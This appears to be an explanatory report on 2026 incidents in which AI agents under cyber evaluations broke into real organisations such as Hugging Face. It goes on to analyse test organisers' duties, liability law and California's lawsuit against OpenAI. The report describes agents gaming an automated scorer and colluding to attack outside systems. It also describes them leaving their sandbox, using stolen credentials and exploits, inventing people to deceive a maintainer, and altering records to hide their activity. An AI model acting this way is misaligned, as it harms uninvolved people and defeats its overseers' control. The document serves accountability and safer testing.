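According to OpenAI, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in OpenAI's products, and without the products' system prompts and automatic reviews of agents' planned actions.

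OpenAI let outsiders check part of its account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

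They trace the attack to tasks that had no legitimate solution. They cite an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited through the assigned flaw, which would be roughly 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and many of those with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

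OpenAI writes that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure their tasks were impossible. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined anyway because they thought the research into cheating would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack, but other agents sent them requests and assignments, which they may have taken as instructions.

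Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They took login details for internal systems, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. They also stored stolen material in somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

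OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs before the intrusion began.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent in training using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it |
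| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to another ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |
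| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert, and OpenAI first contacted it as a possible victim. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realise in early July how significant the agents' messages were. But on 27 June, responders had already connected the alert to agents that were exchanging messages and probing the network.

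The independent investigation supports OpenAI's dates for the attack and its description of the models. It does not cover the decisions of 27 June and 7 July because OpenAI's detection and response were outside its agreed scope. The only account of those decisions is OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Because they had too much material to read by hand, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. They acknowledge that they could not rule out that it misled them.

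### Known and new methods in the intrusion

Some of the agents' methods were very old. On 10 July, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The agents combined these with vulnerabilities they discovered in Hugging Face's systems. They also used public web services in ways the services' developers had probably never imagined, and found zero-days in software that OpenAI was running. One of those zero-days now has a CVE identifier, which means it is listed in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

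The clearest use of a published exploit came on 19 July, against OpenAI. Agents noticed that a machine they were using had a recently published Linux flaw. They fetched the public exploit, adapted it to the machine and gained much greater control over OpenAI's systems. This counts as adaptation on the scale from replay to invention. OpenAI states that the attacks on its own systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, so that intrusion is not an example of agents using this exploit.

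Even so, the episode shows that withholding a catalogue does not by itself keep known methods from an agent. These agents downloaded a published method when they needed one. Removing their internet access would have prevented that, but they could still have used what the model had learned in training or what other agents had found.

The agents' message board also came to work much like a catalogue. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files on it, including tools, login details and accounts of what had worked. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to try it. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined the attack. The method had already been tested, which was also the main strength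 of the store of verified exploits that Liwei Yu and colleagues gave their agents.

Later agents could also use knowledge that earlier agents had shared. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model came across material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator control of a service at OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues judge from reading the records that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Nobody has run the same agents without the message board, so how much the board helped is unknown.

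### The AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI ran its test to compare an existing practice network with a new one. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents running seven models made 122 attempts at a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. Claude Mythos 5 made 43 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol made 35.

AISI isolated the agents from its other systems but gave them access to the open internet so that they could download tools and have the resources of a capable human attacker. AISI does not mention supplying an attack catalogue, but the agents could search the web for public ones.

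AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it often does to measure a model's full ability. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. Earlier experience had not suggested that models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their developers intend, needed such instructions.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits.

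| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figures for Mythos 5. But the 21% is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's long campaign. The runs were also not independent, because that agent left public messages inviting other agents to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

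The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project that it seems to have wrongly linked to its task. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. It also sent real people messages, some of which contained harmful files. When somebody publicly objected to the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

Security professionals have long known these methods and the reasons they failed. The maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment, though the agent briefly accessed that environment, according to the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) description of a diagram from AISI's technical report. AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm, but it concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being careful.

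On the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The alert came from general monitoring, since AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI also contacted the other people and organisations affected.

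AISI writes that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled classifiers attacked real targets. Mistakes in the test may have contributed too. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by leaving the intended scope. But AISI found that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

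Another possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought it was attacking simulated people. AISI's researchers tested this in simulated copies of the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but milder problems.

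### Irregular's test networks

Irregular builds test environments for several AI companies, including Anthropic. Each of these Anthropic tests was a capture-the-flag exercise set in a fictional scenario. Anthropic supplied a prompt stating that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew the connection was open until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

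In at least one scenario, the model's instructions gave the name of a fictional company and the internal addresses where it should find the target. The name also belonged to a real website. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says its engineers normally check for such overlaps but missed this one. Anthropic's prompts did not state which systems were in scope. Neither company mentions an attack catalogue.

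The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses to prevent misuse of its public models. Anthropic described three incidents in July and added a fourth in September.

| Model | What it did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Few details published |
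| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked the real company that shared the fictional target's name, in four runs | Took login details, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public library | Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one to enter a security company's database |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Gained access, then stopped when it realised that the target was real |

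In the three incidents Anthropic described in July, the models used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords and looking for systems that required no login. They found no complex vulnerabilities. Irregular adds that the site with the shared name lacked several common protections, so it was easy for most of the strongest models to attack. A catalogue would probably have helped very little against such targets, because any capable model has learned these methods in training.

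Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly described the real systems as simulated. In September, it concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It said the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real, and had shown a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

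The strongest evidence for the new explanation came when Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 from a different incident, which makes it less likely that the open connection and misleading prompt fully explain what happened.

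Nobody noticed the incidents while they were happening. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 July, it stopped all its cyber evaluations and started reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day, it had identified three incidents. On 27 July, it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had detected the attack. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

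The review had missed some records. While preparing material for an independent investigation by METR in August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. It then searched roughly 481 million records of tests and training and found no other cases as serious. By September, it had notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

Irregular reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That makes them hard to find, but evaluators run so many simulations that even rare failures happen repeatedly. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a company should expect ten incidents in 100,000 simulations.

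The total number of incidents is still unclear. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular treats the public disclosures as a single underlying issue and doesn't say how many incidents there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with the same cause are still separate incidents. Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were notified, but doesn't say when. Neither Irregular nor its customers have said publicly whether they told any regulators.

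## What the organisers of a test owe to others

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all deliberately switched off some safeguards before their agents attacked real organisations. They had good reason to, because organisers test a model before release to find out what a capable attacker could do with it. Such an attacker will get round refusals, collect good tools and download every useful catalogue. An agent tested without those advantages will probably score lower than the attacker's agent would, and a laboratory that trusts the low score may release the model with too little protection. OpenAI says it runs tests like ExploitGym without its products' classifiers to estimate a model's maximum ability and design safeguards to match. Anthropic gives nearly the same reason, but adds that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

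People who remove a model's refusals, give it working exploits and tell it to break into one system should expect that it may break into another. Because this harm is easier to foresee, they owe strangers more care than someone testing an ordinary chatbot does.

Opinions differ on how much OpenAI could have foreseen. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation from start to finish by themselves. OpenAI therefore had no public precedent to learn from, which counts in its favour. But the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they* points to the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May, which had co-authors from OpenAI. In that paper's experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had captured the other 90 through a flaw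 other than the assigned one. This is fairly weak evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the incident, because exploiting an unassigned flaw in a practice program is very different from attacking a company.

OpenAI's own records are stronger evidence. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run reached the internet and used other people's exposed login details to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack, but one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access at around the same time.

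Anyone who runs such a test now has much less excuse for overlooking the risk. After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler described the risk as "no longer hypothetical" in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, predicts in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the next organisation in this position may find it harder to plead ignorance.

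### Duties to people outside the test

Two older documents help to show what this care involves. The 2008 NIST guide by Souppaya and Scarfone covers tests on systems whose owners have agreed to them. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, sets out four principles for research on computers and networks: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. Neither document deals with agents that choose their own targets, but most of the reasoning still applies.

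Beneficence means weighing the likely benefits of research against the likely harm. Organisers can do this only if they have stated the question they want to answer, because it determines which dangerous materials the agent needs. They need neither an exploit collection nor an internet connection to learn whether a model can find a flaw in source code. If they want to learn how much a public exploit collection would help a criminal, they need the collection, but still no route to real targets. A saved copy of the tools that agents might download could have been enough for AISI's comparison of two practice networks, though it would have made the test somewhat less realistic.

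Stating the question a test is meant to answer also gives organisers a reason to check that each task can be solved. An impossible task measures very little, and it can lead a persistent agent to look outside the test, as seems to have happened with ExploitGym.

Consent is the main difference between a penetration test and a crime, and only a system's owner can give it. Under the NIST guide, the parties agree on the permitted targets and methods in the rules of engagement. To test an agent with internet access, the organisers would need consent from the owners of every service where it might open an account and every public library where it might upload code. Nobody could get consent from all of them, which is a strong argument against connecting such an agent to the open internet. The Menlo Report's principle of respect for persons also covers people whom research affects without studying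 them, such as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive with invented people.

Organisers should also tell the agent which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have used the internet if the prompt had explained this clearly. But AISI found that instructions can't replace a barrier.

Organisers must make the barriers around a model strong enough for its abilities. OpenAI let its agents use one internal service to install software, and the agents found unknown flaws in that service. Organisers who test whether a model can discover such flaws, called zero-days, cannot safely assume that the software confining the model has none. They need several independent barriers, so that the model cannot escape through a single undiscovered flaw. They also need to check, from the agent's own machine, that it cannot reach the internet. Anthropic lists this check and live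 monitoring among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

Even good isolation may not last. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the OpenAI incident, said in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they still have the same motives. Organisers must therefore plan for an escape.

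The organisers need someone able and willing to stop the test. Under the template in the NIST guide, the parties agree in advance on what will halt a test, whom to contact, and how testing may resume. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether agents probing the network should continue. With a written rule that any scan beyond the assigned machines ends the run, they would not have had to decide. Organisers also need a rule for restarting. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after fixing the weaknesses it knew about, and agents were on the internet again by the next day.

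Stopping a test means losing time and computing, and may delay a release, so people with a deadline should not be the only ones who decide whether to stop. In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET writes that OpenAI's own timeline showed the attack was not too fast to stop. He blames people who failed to control their agents, rather than a rogue AI.

When a test harms somebody, prompt notice lets them change passwords, look for damage and warn their own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both notified those affected reasonably quickly once they knew, but Anthropic discovered its incidents months after the first one. Organisers can give prompt notice only if they check their records soon after a test.

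They should also share those records. Mishcon de Reya reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attacker's actions with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The attacking agents had no such restrictions. An organiser can reduce this disadvantage by giving the victim a full log of the agent's actions and access to a model that will help interpret it.

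### What "autonomous" can hide

Organisers also owe the public an accurate account of what they supplied. An agent is "autonomous" if it chooses its own steps, even if the organisers gave it thousands of ready-made exploits, but readers may take the word to mean that it had no help.

Suppose an evaluator announces that an AI agent autonomously broke into 80 of 100 targets. Its report could include the comparison runs below, all with the same targets, time limit and budget. The figures are invented.

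| What attacked the targets | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|
| Agent with catalogue | 80 |
| Agent with a saved copy of the public web | 70 |
| Agent with catalogue, minus entries that match the targets | 50 |
| Agent with no reference material | 45 |
| Simple program that tries every stored exploit, without a model | 40 |

With the catalogue, the agent achieves 80 − 45 = 35 more break-ins than with no help, but only 80 − 70 = 10 more than with the web. Removing the matching entries reduces the agent's break-ins by 30, so most of the benefit comes from having the exact answers and little from general advice. The last row weakens the headline most, because a program with no AI achieves half as many break-ins as the agent. The announcement would be true, but readers would learn as much from it about unpatched software as about the model.

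The evaluator would also need enough targets. With 100 in each run, the difference between 80% with the catalogue and 70% with the web has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, treating the runs as independent. Chance could therefore explain the whole difference. With 300, the margin falls to about 7 points. Comparing results target by target can narrow it further.

A saved copy of the web is safer than a live connection, and evaluators can give every model the same copy. However, the copy goes out of date, and the agent cannot use it to practise on live services.

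A fair report would also describe any hints from people, the number of attempts, which safeguards were off and which defences were missing. Organisers can do this without helping attackers by giving the catalogue's type, size and date, and saying whether it covered the targets, while keeping its contents private. Guan and colleagues, for example, could have reported a run of their worm without its library and still kept the library secret.

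Leaving out this information can also make a model look weaker than it is. If an agent succeeded using only what it learned in training, readers who assume it had a catalogue will underestimate it. The organisers left this information out of their reports on the 2026 incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how much the models contributed by themselves.

### When a test is contracted out

Anthropic and Irregular each had part of the information needed to prevent the incidents in their tests, since one wrote the prompt and the other built the network. Anthropic has written that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This attitude is good for repairing a system, because each company that adopts it fixes everything it can, but it is less useful for deciding who should compensate a victim.

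A laboratory knows its model best and decides which safeguards to remove, so it should demand evidence that the network is closed before connecting the model. It can also stop supplying the model if something goes wrong. An outside evaluator is responsible for the environment it builds, including making sure that no fictional company shares a name with a real one. An evaluator that works for several laboratories, as Irregular does, should also warn every customer immediately if it finds the same fault in all their tests, because it may be the only party able to notice it.

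Responsibility was divided differently in AISI's test. The institute designed and ran the test and chose to allow internet access, so it bore most of the responsibility for exposing strangers to the agents. The developers had a duty to tell AISI about any dangerous behaviour they knew of, and remain responsible for how they trained the models.

A company that only rents out the machines usually cannot see what its customers run on them, and customers would not want it to. It can still offer networks that block outgoing traffic by default, respond quickly to complaints, and cut off a machine that is attacking strangers. If it knows a customer is testing agents that carry out attacks, it should agree with the customer beforehand on whom to call and when to disconnect the agents.

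Employees owe honest reports of what they see, and should stop a run if they see it attacking outsiders and have the authority to stop it. But an engineer on night duty who has no clear rule to apply and no authority to cancel expensive work deserves much less blame than the managers who arranged things that way. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) advise companies to record each decision about safeguards before making it, including the risks, the containment measures and who approved it, mainly as a defence against accusations of recklessness. The record also helps with the problem of many hands, because it names who approved each decision. But if it shows that this person understood a serious risk and ignored it, it will help the company's accusers.

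A contract can settle who checks the network, who watches the runs, who may stop them, who notifies victims and who pays, but it cannot reduce what the companies owe to strangers who never signed it. Under US law, a company is usually not liable for the carelessness of a contractor it hires, but inherently dangerous work is an exception. A victim could argue that testing agents that carry out cyberattacks is inherently dangerous.

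### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A person who knowingly broke into another organisation through an unknown flaw would clearly have committed a crime, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), but the question is harder when an autonomous agent does it.

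Hugging Face had not authorised the break-in, but intent is harder to establish. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack practice programs, but the models "were not told to leave the building", as the broadcaster KQED puts it. A court cannot convict an AI agent, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

Cohen and colleagues suggest getting round this with a clause of the CFAA that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They argue that it could be reckless to run a highly capable model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet. But in that clause, recklessness applies only to the damage. The unauthorised access must still be intentional, so the clause does not cover an accidental intrusion.

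The cases they cite have the same limitation. Robert Morris, who released a worm in 1988, was guilty even though he had not meant to cause the damage it did, but he had written the worm to enter other people's computers. A court let a claim against Porsche proceed after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update. Organisers who believe their network is closed do not mean to enter anyone else's computer. A prosecutor would have a better case against organisers who learned that their agents were attacking a stranger and let them continue.

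It is also unclear who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) discusses a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI assistant can use Amazon's website for a customer. The court decided that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. In an internal test, the laboratory supplies the agent and gives it its task, so by the same reasoning the laboratory might be the one that accesses the computer. But OpenAI had not sent its agents to Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's customers had asked the assistant to visit Amazon.

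Victims can sue under the CFAA for loss or damage, but they have to prove a violation first, so they face the same problem of proving intent. They also cannot use the Act to sue over the negligent design of software. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order telling the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. This may lead to more prosecutions, but it does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

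The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with intent to get access that the person knows is unauthorised. The person need not intend to access any particular computer, so the section can cover a criminal who releases a worm without choosing its victims. Mishcon de Reya doubts that it covers an organiser who never meant to get unauthorised access. Section 3 includes reckless damage, but again only if the person knows the act is unauthorised. The firm asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly.

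The UK Act may come closer to covering some publishers of exploits. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for computer misuse. A publisher who realises that a stranger might misuse a security tool is in a different position from one who sells it to a known criminal.

### Negligence

Negligence fits an accidental intrusion better because the claimant does not have to prove intent. The claimant must show that the organiser owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

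The US judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in every 10,000 runs reaches a real system and does $300,000 of damage. An organiser planning 100,000 runs should expect 10 such incidents and $3 million of damage. A $200,000 check of the network that prevented nine in ten of these incidents would save $2.7 million, so leaving it out would be careless. For 100 runs, the same check would save only about $2,700, and the organiser would need a cheaper precaution. Large automated tests therefore require more care than a few attempts by hand. A more capable agent also raises *P* and *L*.

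When a test causes an accidental intrusion, the organiser cannot argue, as the publisher of an exploit can, that a criminal made the final choice, because no criminal was involved. Nobody's later decision would break the chain of causation between the organiser and the victim's harm, unless a court treated the agent itself as a free and informed person, which seems unlikely.

Victims seeking compensation would still face obstacles. Courts often refuse it for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating a break-in may count as one. An organiser could also argue that the victim was careless, for example by using a weak password.

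Following common practice is not a complete defence against a claim of negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tugs had them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If all AI laboratories tested their agents with inadequate isolation, a court could find all of them negligent.

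### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. The complaint avoids the problem of intent because it doesn't rely on computer-crime law or an ordinary negligence claim.

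Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately removed their protections, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. This claim of fraudulent business practice is perhaps more straightforward, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did.

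The nuisance claim requires a threat to the public, so a break-in at one company may not be enough. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Bonta therefore relies heavily on a wider pattern, including an attack on a foreign government's health database. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. Some of the 80 may have been minor, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would show how serious they were.

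The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI learned about the attack. Bonta writes that OpenAI, by its own account, discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to the technical report, OpenAI learned of the attack from its own alert of 19 July. In both accounts, OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public and give up any profits from the violations. It also seeks repayment of improperly obtained money and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of the roughly 700 agents counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $3.5 million, which is very little for OpenAI. Counting misled customers instead could produce a much larger total. The court's orders may matter more than the penalties,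 since they could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. It is fair to ask why California has sued only one company, but Pusateri's first point does not show that OpenAI took enough care. The later improvements matter to whether the court needs to order further changes, but much less to what OpenAI should have done in June.

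The case is at an early stage, and no ruling on the claims has been announced. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta was still presenting the case to the public in his newsletter on 22 November.

### Who should set the rules

Bonta objects that other people should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. This is close to the Menlo Report's principle of justice, that the burdens and benefits of research should be distributed fairly. A laboratory gets a better product from a test, and the public may get a safer one, but a small company whose database an agent copies benefits no more than the rest of the public.

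The companies involved have called for a common response. Anthropic wants test environments to meet the same security standards as any other system that runs its models, and it has encouraged other laboratories to review their records. It also wants a broader discussion of when the realism that internet access adds to a test justifies the risk. Irregular considers standards for internet access urgent and plans to publish a white paper on them. Pusateri said OpenAI would work with the attorney general's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

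Voluntary standards would leave careful organisers at a disadvantage, because a laboratory that stops its tests after a warning loses time to one that carries on. Companies might also write the rules to fit what they already do. Cotra wants laboratories, researchers and governments to develop minimum standards together, with rules enforced "uniformly and fairly". Such standards could require outside checks of the network before a test and set a deadline for notifying victims. They would also give courts a more definite basis than industry habit for judging whether an organiser had been careful.
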